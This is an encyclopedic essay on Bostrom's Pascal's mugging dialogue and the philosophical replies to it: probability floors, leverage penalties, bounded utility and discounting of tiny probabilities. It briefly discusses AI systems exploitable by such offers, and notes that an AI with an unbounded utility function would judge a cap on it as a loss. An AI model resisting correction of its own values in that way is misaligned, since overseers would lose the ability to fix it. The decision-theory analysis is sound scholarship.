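# Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009): tiny probabilities, vast payoffs and the argument over AI risk

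## The dialogue step by step, and where the problem came from

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises something enormous in return. The promise is almost certainly false, yet if the reward is large enough, the standard rule for weighing chances against gains favours paying. The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. In it, an unarmed mugger meets the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and persuades him to hand over his wallet, even though Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying.

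### Expected utility and Pascal's wager

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. For each option, a person following the rule multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. They then choose the option with the largest total. The philosophers Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use the example of a coin toss in which heads wins $10 and tails costs $1. Taking the bet is worth (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 1) = 4.5 and refusing is worth 0, so the rule favours taking it. Most decisions don't have a coin to fix the odds, so the person uses their own credences, which are the probabilities, from 0 to 1, that they give to claims being true.

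Pascal's wager is an early and notorious application of expected value. In notes published after his death as the *Pensées*, Pascal argued that anyone unsure whether God exists should bet that he does. The believer stakes something finite, perhaps a few worldly pleasures, and could win infinite happiness. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinity, so betting on God beats every finite alternative, however doubtful God's existence may be.

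That argument depends on an infinite reward, which also causes most of its problems. Suppose someone tosses a coin and bets on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the toss has the same expected utility as betting outright. So does a plan to bet on God only if one particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Hájek and Jackson describe a repair that replaces the infinite reward with a large enough finite one. The wager only has to persuade actual people, and there are finitely many of them, so someone among those who give God some chance has the lowest credence. A finite reward large enough to persuade that person will also persuade everyone else who does. Bostrom's mugger does much the same thing, but his finite reward only has to be large enough to persuade Pascal.

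### A threat from outside the Matrix

The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who posted the problem on the blog Overcoming Bias in October 2007. Bostrom credits him in a footnote. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a mugger says that unless he gets five dollars, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

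In 3^^^^3, each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. 3^3 is 27. 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each one the exponent of the three below it. The universe has far too few atoms to write the result out in ordinary digits. 3^^^^3 repeats the tower-building roughly 3^^^3 times.

Yet anyone can describe the number in a few keystrokes, which is Yudkowsky's point. He was thinking about Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives each hypothesis a starting probability of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Complicated stories get low probabilities, but a gigantic number adds little complexity if a short program can generate it. Suppose, for illustration, that going from 3^^^3 victims to 3^^^^3 takes eight more bits of description. The probability falls by a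 factor of 256, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write out. The size of a promise or threat can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

Yudkowsky grants that the mugger's story is more complicated than it sounds. Our world would have to be a simulation, running on a machine with room for almost any computation, and the mugger would have to be in touch with whoever operates it. These requirements lengthen the program and make the probability exponentially smaller, but not by enough to matter. If the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give more or less 3^^^^3.

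He also saw why an old reply to the wager works less well here. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, and since all the rewards are infinite, and so the same size, it is easy to argue that they cancel. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities on each side match exactly, and with 3^^^^3 lives involved, the slightest mismatch settles the decision.

A person would laugh and keep the five dollars, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculated its probabilities by some workable approximation to Solomonoff induction and then acted on the resulting expected values. Such a machine would have no separate common sense to check its instructions against, because, as he puts it, "An AI is its code." A philosopher might try the mugging on it as a joke, and the minute chance of 3^^^^3 deaths would override everything else in the calculation, including the fate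 of the Earth. He considered penalising hypotheses that require huge amounts of computation, but called the idea a hack. The same rule would make it more probable that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which would take much less computation than real galaxies. He had discussed a variant with three colleagues in the summer of 2006, still had no answer he found satisfactory, and invited any analytic philosophers among the blog's readers to offer one.

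Bostrom returned to how the problem applies to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He lists decision theory among the design choices for a superintelligent AI, and names Pascalian muggings as one situation where that choice could matter. He writes that a flawed decision theory might be disastrous, possibly even causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He suggests one stopgap, which is to start the AI with a deliberately simplified rule that ignores esoteric considerations, including some that may turn out to be legitimate, until the AI can work out a better rule.

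Yudkowsky's imagined victim computes expected utilities explicitly, which today's language models are not built to do. In a related puzzle, the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected payout is infinite, though most people would not pay more than $20 to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) reports a test of 28 language models on the game. The models tended to bid low, as people do, but often stopped resembling people when the researchers altered the game. The experiment had no mugger and its odds were known, so it can't settle whether a model would hand over the wallet. But the results make a sensible-looking refusal weak evidence of how the same model would treat the next offer.

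### In the alley

Bostrom dropped the arrow notation, the simulations and the formal theory of probability, but kept the structure. His mugger threatens to shoot Pascal, then realises he has forgotten his gun. Pascal wishes him a nice evening. The mugger then proposes a deal in which Pascal hands over his wallet now and gets double its value tomorrow. He calls this a 200 per cent return, though the profit would be 100 per cent. Pascal declines, and also turns down an offer of ten times the value.

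The mugger then asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he would keep his word. Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers to pay him 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, which makes the offer 20,000 livres. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that is worth 20 livres, so Pascal would come out 10 livres ahead on average.

Pascal has a good answer. His 1 in 1,000 was for the offer of ten times the wallet's value, or 100 livres. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000, and doubts that the man has that much money. His credence only has to fall below 1 in 2,000 for the refusal to be right, since the deal then loses money on average. It can also keep falling as the offers go up. If it falls in exact proportion to the sum promised, ten times the money is a tenth as likely to arrive. Then 100 livres at 1 in 1,000 is worth a tenth of a livre on average,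 and so are 20,000 livres at 1 in 200,000 and every larger offer, so the mugger can never get the wallet just by promising more.

The mugger now recognises his victim as M. Pascal, who maximises expected utility and measures it in happy days of life. Pascal confirms this and adds that his utility is unbounded, meaning that it has no upper limit. Two thousand happy days are twice as good to him as one thousand. He is not averse to risk, and he values a happy day equally however far in the future it lies.

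The mugger then says that he has magical powers. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can provide any finite amount of money or utility he promises. Pascal is unimpressed but admits that this is possible, and puts the probability at one in a quadrillion, or 10^−15. The mugger next asks how probable it is that he has these powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night. Pascal thinks a real Operator might well be truthful about this too, and answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16.

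Dividing the second of those figures by the first gives a 1 in 10 chance that the mugger keeps his word if he really is an Operator. A few minutes earlier, Pascal gave a common thief a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping a promise of 100 livres. Oddly, he now trusts a magician a hundred times as much, on promises of unlimited size.

The rest is arithmetic. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger calls that 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days, at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, would be worth exactly 1 Util, which makes it a fair trade. Feeling generous, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18. That is a happy life about 200,000 times as long as the present age of the universe. The expected gain, less the price of the wallet, is

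10^18 × 10^−16 − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 Utils.

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics. He asks whether the deal is legitimate, since he is trying to be a good Christian, and the mugger assures him that it is foreign trade and will benefit many orphans. Pascal's last doubt is that he may be confused about infinity, since infinite values lead to paradoxes and critics have attacked his wager on that ground. The mugger replies that his powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

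Pascal's doubt about infinity doesn't help him, because every quantity in the calculation is finite. Unbounded utility means only that there is always a larger finite reward. The coin-toss objection to the wager doesn't apply here either. If Pascal let a coin decide whether to hand over the wallet, his expected surplus would be 49.5 Utils instead of 99, so he does better by handing it over. Moving from infinite to finite stakes removes the best-known technical objections to the wager, but Pascal still loses his wallet.

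### One probability for every promise

Pascal lost the argument when he answered the question about magical powers, before he heard the final offer. While the mugger was naming sums of money, Pascal could assign a separate credence to each sum and lower it as the sums rose. He could no longer do this once he gave a single probability, p, to the claim that the mugger would keep any promise he made. If that claim is true, the mugger will deliver 10 Utils if he promises 10, and 10^18 if he promises 10^18. A claim cannot be more probable than something that follows from it, so for every reward the mugger might name, Pascal's credence that he would receive it must be at least p.

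That sets a minimum probability, p, so the mugger can justify any demand by promising a large enough reward. If the victim must give up c and is promised R, complying is worth at least p × R − c, which is positive whenever R exceeds c/p. For the wallet, c is 1 Util and p is 10^−16, so the mugger has to promise more than 10^16 happy days. For possessions worth 10,000 happy days, he would have had to promise more than 10^20. Greater scepticism wouldn't have saved Pascal either. At a credence of 10^−100, the mugger would only have to name a number above 10^100, which takes no more effort.

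Only a credence of exactly zero would be low enough, and Pascal had already agreed that the story was possible. Many philosophers hold that a rational person assigns zero only to what is impossible, though Hájek and Jackson note that this rule fails in some ordinary cases. For example, the probability that a radium atom decays at precisely noon is zero, but it could still happen. Less drastically, Pascal could refuse to name any odds until he has heard the offer.

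Pascal loses his wallet because he conceded that his utility is unbounded. If no life could be worth more than 10^15 Utils to him, the best conceivable promise would have an expected value of a tenth of a Util, and he could refuse the offer. Pascal also conceded that he has no aversion to risk and does not discount the future. The mugger remarks that he doesn't necessarily need these two concessions, but that they make things easier. If Pascal valued later days less, the mugger could promise more of them, or promise utility directly, as he claims he can.

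The floor also makes the mugger nearly unnecessary. Hájek and Jackson suggest picking someone at random in a stadium. There is some tiny probability that this person has the powers Bostrom's mugger claims and would reward a gift just as generously, so by the same arithmetic one should offer them the wallet, and then do the same with the next person. But these strangers might also repay the gift with long stretches of misery, and Hájek and Jackson find it hard to see how the calculation would then come out.

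Yudkowsky's victim makes no such blanket concession. He hears the threat first and may lower his credence as the number of victims rises. But if his credence depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the threat, it falls more slowly than the number of victims grows. A mugging requires only some promise whose size multiplied by its probability exceeds the price. Such a promise exists if the probability has a fixed minimum, or if it falls more slowly than the stakes rise. An answer that addressed only Pascal's careless reply in the alley would therefore not resolve Yudkowsky's case.

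The two stories also differ in whom the victim is asked to care about. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens strangers, so his threat would not move someone indifferent to simulated people. Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal himself a reward, and the orphans come up only after the calculation is finished. A completely selfish man with Pascal's utility function would also lose his wallet, and a policy of never giving in to threats would not protect him, because by then nobody is threatening him.

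## Replies that dispute the probabilities

Pascal did the multiplication correctly. If handing over the wallet is still absurd, either the rule of maximising expected utility is wrong or he put the wrong numbers into it. Disputing the numbers appeals to people who want to keep the rule, but they have to explain either why a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, which already sounds dismissive, was far too high, or which other probabilities Pascal failed to count.

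### Refusing to go first

"Counting on numbers", a reply by the philosopher Peter Baumann (2009) printed directly after Bostrom's dialogue in *Analysis*, describes a game in which two people each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. Baumann then changes the rules slightly. The first player names n, the second names m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, since m/n is greater than 1 exactly when m is larger than n. Pascal and the mugger also play this game in the alley, where Pascal named 10^16 when he gave his odds and the mugger, going second, said 10^18. Baumann argues that Pascal's credence should depend on the size of the promise, so Pascal should not have settled on it before he knew what the promise was.

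The philosophers Avram Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, rewrite the end of the dialogue so that Pascal makes this complaint himself. When the mugger asks for the odds that he will keep any promise at all, Pascal objects that the mugger might promise a round square chocolate cake. The mugger agrees to promise only what is possible and concedes that Pascal may lower his estimate after hearing the offer. Pascal gives a range, from one in 10 quadrillion down to "infinitesimally above zero", but the mugger wants a definite lower bound. Pascal then sees that the mugger can outweigh any bound with a large enough reward, and he refuses to name odds until he has heard the offer.

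*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, objects to Baumann's reply. It argues that if magic can produce one extra happy day, it can presumably produce 10^18 of them, so Pascal's credence should depend on how likely the mugger is to have magic, not on how many happy days he offers.

One reader of the post replied with an example. Suppose you give a 1 in 10^30 chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise, and he then promises to do an easy card trick. You would now put the chance that he delivers at something like 0.8, so the odds on "any promise" are a poor guide to the odds on a particular one. But an easy card trick doesn't need magic, so the example shows only that a particular promise can be more likely than the blanket claim. Pascal needs the particular promise to be less likely, which means that hearing it has to make him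 doubt the powers themselves.

Hiller and Hasan point out that a being with the powers the mugger claims would be unlikely to want a stranger's wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger is lying. This gives Pascal a good reason to lower his credence, but only by some fixed factor, and the mugger could offset that by promising more.

Keeping his odds to himself doesn't help Pascal either, because he has a credence whether or not he announces it. If he declines to form one, Hiller and Hasan's mugger asks which other events he would refuse to assign probabilities to, and why. Pascal has no good answer, and without probabilities he cannot calculate expected utilities for anything.

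### Letting the probability fall

So going second is useful only if Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows. The mugger in the 2023 dialogue asks him for a function that gives the probability of delivery for every promise of x days of bliss. Pascal proposes

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

A promise of one day of bliss gets a probability of about one in a billion. The expected gain from a promise of x days is x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)), which rises with x but never reaches a millionth of a day (under a tenth of a second), because x is less than x + 1,000. Bostrom's Pascal valued his wallet at a whole day, so with these probabilities no promise could justify handing it over.

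To value the deal before he hears the promise, Pascal also has to guess what the mugger will offer. He puts the probability of a promise of n days at 1/2^n, so that the probabilities add up to 1. His expected gain is then the sum, over every n from 1 upwards, of

n / (2^n × 10^6 × (n + 1,000)).

This comes to about 2 × 10^−9 of a day. Hiller and Hasan print 1 × 10^−9, though nothing turns on the difference.

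The mugger now calls in his Boss. She has arranged that, if he would have promised n days, 2^n colleagues will silently promise Pascal n days each, and the mugger sees no reason why any of them should be less likely to deliver than he is. Multiplying by the number of colleagues cancels the 2^n in the denominator of each term, leaving n / (10^6 × (n + 1,000)). These terms rise towards 10^−6, so infinitely many of them add up to infinity. Pascal protests that the story about the colleagues has perhaps a one in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being true, but dividing every term by 10^18 still leaves an infinite total.

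The St. Petersburg game also has an infinite expected payout, but Hiller and Hasan think the mugging is the deeper problem. A gambler can turn down the St. Petersburg game because no casino has unlimited money. Pascal has already allowed for the likelihood that the mugger can't pay, and the expected-value sum still diverges. The mugging also doesn't require a casino, since anyone can make Pascal the mugger's offer at any time.

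Pascal then replaces x in his denominator with 2^x, which makes the sum converge. He also divides by 10^16 because he finds the helpers so implausible. The deal, with the helpers included, is then worth about 5 × 10^−24 of a day (the published figure is 1 × 10^−25). But if the Boss went from 2^x helpers to 4^x, the sum would diverge again and Pascal would need a third function. He admits that he doesn't know what the function should be, only that it must keep the sum finite. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and he has a point, since Pascal is choosing his probabilities to get the decision he already wanted.

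Still, Pascal gave up his first function too early. He had applied it to a single mugger's promise. If he had applied it to the total number of days on offer from anyone, the helpers would have raised the total and lowered its probability to match. His expected gain would then have stayed below a millionth of a day, however many helpers turned up. But he lacked a reason to believe that probabilities really do fall in proportion to the total.

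### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post that a claim to control people's fates starts out less probable the more people it involves, because hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of people. Yudkowsky took up the idea in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where he calls it a leverage penalty. He argues roughly that if at most ten people can count as solely responsible for an event, and at most ten such events can settle any one person's fate, then someone picked at random has at most a 100/X chance of deciding the fate of X people. A mugger therefore gains nothing by claiming to affect more people.

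Hanson's argument is about numbers of people, while Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself. One could perhaps extend the argument by counting days instead of people, since very few days in a life of 10^18 happy days can be ones on which all the others depended.

Yudkowsky's main worry is that the penalty would make people reject even very strong evidence. In his story, a shabby stranger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of 10^100). The victim puts the probability at one in a googolplex and refuses. The stranger then tears open the sky and appears through the gap at a console with a button that would save everyone, while people in the next street scream. The victim still refuses, because overcoming such a low prior probability would take on the order of 10^100 bits of evidence, far more than a human brain can take in. It would always be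 more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake the scene.

A few days later a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. That would give today's humans influence over a googolplex lives, so he has to reject the equations as well. This is a serious objection, because the victim rejects good evidence about physics for a reason unrelated to physics.

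The penalty is easier to overcome at the scale of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes, very loosely, that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that about 10^11 humans have lived so far. The prior probability of being among the few who decide what happens to all that life is then around 10^−68. But it takes only about 226 bits of evidence to overcome those odds, and he reckons that the eyes deliver a megabit every second, so looking around the room provides enough evidence.

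He also found a partial solution for the larger numbers. Suppose the stranger promises to save 3^^^3 people, and the victim's credence starts at 1/3^^^3. The hole in the sky is at least a billion times more likely if the stranger is telling the truth. This raises the credence to 10^9/3^^^3, and multiplying by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars. The victim pays, though he is still almost certain that the stranger is lying. This is an improvement because his decision now depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise, but Yudkowsky finds the reasoning "overly clever".

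The leverage penalty alone doesn't protect the victim from a mugger who asks for little. Before the sky opens and gives the victim evidence, multiplying 3^^^3 lives by a probability of 1/3^^^3 gives one expected life, which is a bargain at five dollars. In Yudkowsky's telling, the victim haggles the price down to a penny and pays it. Worse, there are infinitely many such claims, each worth one expected life, so their total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore multiplies the leverage penalty by the older complexity penalty, the 2^−K of Solomonoff induction, which makes the terms shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

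If he saw a hole in the sky, he would suspect that he had got the prior wrong and rethink it from scratch. He insists that the mugger would have to produce the hole, not just ask him to imagine one. He admits that rethinking a prior in this way is logically incoherent, but defends it as what a mind with limited computing power has to do. He is vague about exactly when such a mind should start rethinking. He offered the two penalties as the best idea he had, and labelled the problem "semi-open", which he later changed to "wide-open".

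### Pulling wild estimates back

While Hanson reasons from a person's place among everyone who will ever live, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked at how people arrive at their estimates. In 2011 he proposed a solution to Pascal's mugging in GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. He objected to choosing a charity by an explicit formula full of guesses. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a critique of his argument, describes his method as treating each estimate as a noisy measurement of the true value. Very high returns are rare, so when a shaky calculation produces one, the most likely explanation is an error in the calculation, even if the person who made it was unbiased.

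Suppose the true values of actions follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates the value of one action at X, with a standard error also equal to X. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives a best guess of X / (X² + 1) for the true value. An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, one of 10 to about 0.1, and one of 1,000 to about 0.001. Under these assumptions, the mugger makes his offer less attractive by raising it. If better evidence cut the standard error on the estimate of 1,000 to 0.1, the best guess would be about 990.

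The result depends on the bell curve, though, which makes enormous values very rare. Solomonoff induction makes them far less rare, and someone who starts from that prior can make every adjustment Karnofsky asks for and still conclude that the mugger's offer is worth accepting. Karnofsky's prior is sensible for charities, where people have a record of what such projects usually achieve. No comparable record exists for Operators of the Seventh Dimension, so anyone who uses a bell curve there is assuming the answer Yudkowsky was looking for.

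### Many muggers

In Hiller and Hasan's version, after Pascal has run out of functions, a stranger enters the alley and asks what might happen if Pascal keeps his wallet. One of the mugger's colleagues might reward him with 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but Pascal reminds him that nobody is supposed to assign zero probability to something possible. The mugger tricked Pascal by drawing his attention only to remote chances that supported handing over the wallet, and not to equally remote chances that supported keeping it. Once Pascal notices both, he can pair them off and ignore them.

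This doesn't justify ignoring small probabilities in general. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal accepts that one more car journey has a slight chance of making the climate worse, and that this outweighs the chance of its making things better. As another example, the mugger says he might be about to knock Pascal out, though the chance of his doing it in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute. Pascal quickly steps back, since this reduces every one of those chances and no opposing chances offset them.

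This reply resembles the old rival-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. With finite stakes, as Yudkowsky saw in 2007, it works only if Pascal is about as likely to get the reward by keeping his wallet as by paying. Bostrom's figures show how close the two probabilities must be. Pascal values his wallet at one day of life and sees a 10^−16 chance that the mugger will give him 10^18 days for it. He should pay if paying raises the probability of the reward by more than 10^−18, so the chance of getting it for keeping the wallet must be within 1 per cent of 10^−16. If the mugger multiplies his offer by 100, it must be within a hundredth of 1 per cent. In *Pascal's Muggle* Yudkowsky adds that even if the probabilities balanced perfectly beforehand, the conversation would upset the balance, because a stranger who says he will save people has given some evidence, however feeble, that he is more likely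 to save them than to kill them.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the philosopher Dylan Balfour tests the idea on a trip to the shops. His Pascal, a descendant of the original, can drive to one of two shops. The road to the first passes a diplomatic building, so he is slightly more likely to crash into an envoy about to broker a treaty that would reduce the risk of nuclear war. Pascal replies with a story about the second shop. It uses bright orange packaging, which puts people on edge, while the first shop uses a calming light blue. If he helps the first shop stay in business, some future leader may buy groceries there and be less inclined to do something rash. The mugger points out that being able to tell a story about each shop doesn't make the stories equally likely, and that with humanity's whole future at stake, the smallest difference in likelihood decides where Pascal should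 shop.

Hiller and Hasan answer in a footnote that their argument works against Balfour only where the remote risks are symmetrical, which they think is true of at least some of his cases. Their stranger also concedes that some of the possibilities may be likelier than others, but says Pascal has no reason to favour one set over the other. This seems too quick, because having no reason to think that one side is larger is different from having a reason to think that the two are equal to within one part in a hundred, or in a googolplex. In the alley Pascal does have evidence pointing both ways: the mugger's word and the fact that he wants the wallet. The second may well outweigh the first, in which case Pascal should keep his money. But his reason for keeping it would then be an imbalance between the probabilities, and an imbalance in the other direction would favour handing it over.

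### When the sum has no value

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician and one of the colleagues who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved a result that bears on all of these replies. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) considers an agent whose environment takes a whole number as input and returns another as output. The input can be thought of as an action and the output as its consequence. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one.

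De Blanc assumes that the agent gives every computable function that fits the results so far a probability above zero. He also assumes that some computable rule takes a program's number in a list of all programs and returns a positive lower bound on the probability of the function it computes, such as 2^−n for the nth program. Finally, he assumes that utility is unbounded and that its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function. Any computable, unbounded utility function meets this condition. Under these assumptions, the sum that defines the expected utility of the new input does not converge.

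The proof uses a quantity B(j), the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for the new input. Like the "busy beaver" numbers, B outgrows every computable function. For each j, de Blanc takes the program with the largest output and turns it into an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value. Because this conversion is computable, the environment's probability is at least one over some computable function of j. B exceeds that function infinitely often, and each time it does, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge. Bounded utilities always give a sum that converges, so a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

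If Pascal accepts these assumptions, neither paying nor refusing has an expected utility, so his rule gives him no advice. The many-muggers reply doesn't help, because he would be subtracting one undefined total from another, and the answer would depend on the order in which he paired off the chances. Yudkowsky's combined penalty does produce a finite sum, but only by violating the assumption about the lower bound. The penalty for a hypothesis depends on how large a payoff it leads to, and no computable rule can set a lower bound on the resulting probability from the program's number alone. Anyone who wants to keep unbounded utility by adjusting probabilities must therefore let them depend on the size of the payoff as well as the complexity of the hypothesis.

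Two years later de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. He considered several ways to avoid it: the agent could rule out some computable environments, have a utility function that no computer could calculate, or care about something other than its own perceptions. The 2009 proof assumes that the agent cares only about its perceptions, which he compares to caring about how one perceives one's family and not about the family itself. He thought the simplest solution might be to put a limit on utility.

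*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar restriction by a different argument. It concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. The paper requires AIXI's utility function to be continuous, meaning roughly that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In one example, the agent ought to take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. Every continuous function on the paper's space of infinite histories is also bounded.

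## Replies that change the decision rule, or accept the trade

De Blanc's suggested limit on utility would also let Pascal keep his wallet without changing his credence of one in 10 quadrillion. Other philosophers keep his utilities unchanged but change the rule for combining them with probabilities, and a few argue that long shots like his can be worth taking.

### A ceiling on utility

Suppose x happy days are worth 10^6 × x / (x + 10^6) Utils to Pascal. One day is still worth almost exactly 1 Util, but no life, however long, is worth a million. The mugger's 10^18 days are then worth just under a million Utils, and a one in 10 quadrillion chance of them is worth about 10^−10 Utils. Promising more days would barely raise that value, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

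The same ceiling makes him turn down offers that look excellent. A billion happy days are worth about 999,001 Utils to him and 10^18 days about 1,000,000. If he already had the billion days, he would refuse to swap them for a 99.9 per cent chance of a life a billion times as long. With a higher ceiling, the same problem would arise for longer lives.

The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give an example without long odds, in which someone must choose between two bets on a fair coin. On heads, the first bet gives 10^10 years of happy life and the second gives 10^80. On tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. If 10^10 years already come close enough to the ceiling on value, the extra years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away, and the person should choose the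 first bet.

A ceiling on value can even favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe a past as happy as the present but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. If the history is true, the world is already near the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. An act that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, could therefore rank higher.

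Yudkowsky's mugger threatens deaths instead of promising happiness, so his victim would need a floor on utility as well as a ceiling, and further deaths would hardly matter near that floor. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor harder to believe than a ceiling, because extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

An AI that could rewrite its own utility function might put an upper bound on it to become immune to muggers. But it would have to judge that change by its existing function. If that function were unbounded, the AI would see each future mugging as an opportunity and the bound as a loss.

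Bounded utility is also appealing partly because, without it, games like St. Petersburg have infinite expected values and so can't be compared. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, argues that they can be compared using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. In his system 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number, ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. If the St. Petersburg prizes start at 2 Utils, each possible toss adds 1 to the expected value, so the game is worth ω. A half chance of playing is worth ω/2.

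This weakens one argument for a ceiling, but it doesn't help Pascal with the mugger, where nothing was infinite. It also doesn't always give an answer when a sum has no ordinary value. In Ord's system, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals either −ω/2 or ω/2 + 1/2, depending on an arbitrary choice in how the numbers are constructed. If Pascal's good and bad prospects alternate in this way, he still can't tell whether their total is positive.

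### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton (2019) argues that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death. He thinks they should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter.

Monton's threshold of about 5 × 10^−16 lets Pascal keep his wallet, but only narrowly. Pascal gives the mugger's whole story a probability of 10^−16, which is below the threshold, but he gives the magical powers alone 10^−15, which is above it. If he had been sure that a mugger with those powers would be honest, the whole story would also have been above the threshold and he would have had to pay.

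A common defence of expected value is that it works in the long run. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on LessWrong, explains that this is supposed to cover even one-off bets, because someone who takes many different bets of equal expected value will probably end up with about the average. But Pascal would have to meet about 10^16 muggers to expect one payment, which would take about 300 million years at one mugging a second. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) calls Monton's version of this objection the "YOLO" argument, because people live only once and not for long.

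Pruss (2023) supports Monton with a shortened St. Petersburg game, in which the player wins nothing if the coin hasn't landed heads after a fixed number of tosses. With enough tosses allowed, the game's expected value outweighs a decade of torture. If the torture is as bad as losing a million Utils and the prizes start at 2 Utils, a limit of just over a million tosses is enough, although the player has only about a one in 500,000 chance of winning a prize that outweighs the torture.

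The obvious objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 0.00001, the example Beckstead and Thomas use, someone with unbounded utility would give up any finite good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize, but nothing for a chance just below 0.00001, even though that bet is only slightly worse.

Small risks also add up. Suppose the threshold for ignoring a risk is one in a million, and some act has a one in two million chance of killing a bystander. A person who ignores the risk each time and performs the act a million times has about a 39 per cent chance of killing someone. They could avoid this by judging all the acts together, but they would then need a rule for which acts to group.

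One can split outcomes in the same way. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. A person who considered them separately would therefore ignore even a 50% chance of ten good years. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude an unlikely possibility become indifferent to how unlikely it is and how bad it would be.

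Beckstead and Thomas offer a repair they call tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes except to break ties. An outcome counts as extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. The ten good years now count however finely one divides them, while the mugger's reward is still ignored. But a chance just above the threshold of saving one life still beats a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting, including this one, leads either to verdicts much like the ones it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences.

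Wilkinson also rejects a defence of discounting based on human limits. Nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so perhaps people who may ignore a probability of zero may also ignore any probability below some small margin, ε. But if every rule needs a margin, the rule of ignoring probabilities below ε needs one too, so people may ignore any probability below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually every probability.

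### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) looks for a rule that would allow Pascal to pay without requiring him to. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney proposes that people must reject dominated options but may choose any of the rest. Paying the mugger gives Pascal a better chance of an enormously long life but a worse chance of keeping what he has, so neither option dominates and he may choose either.

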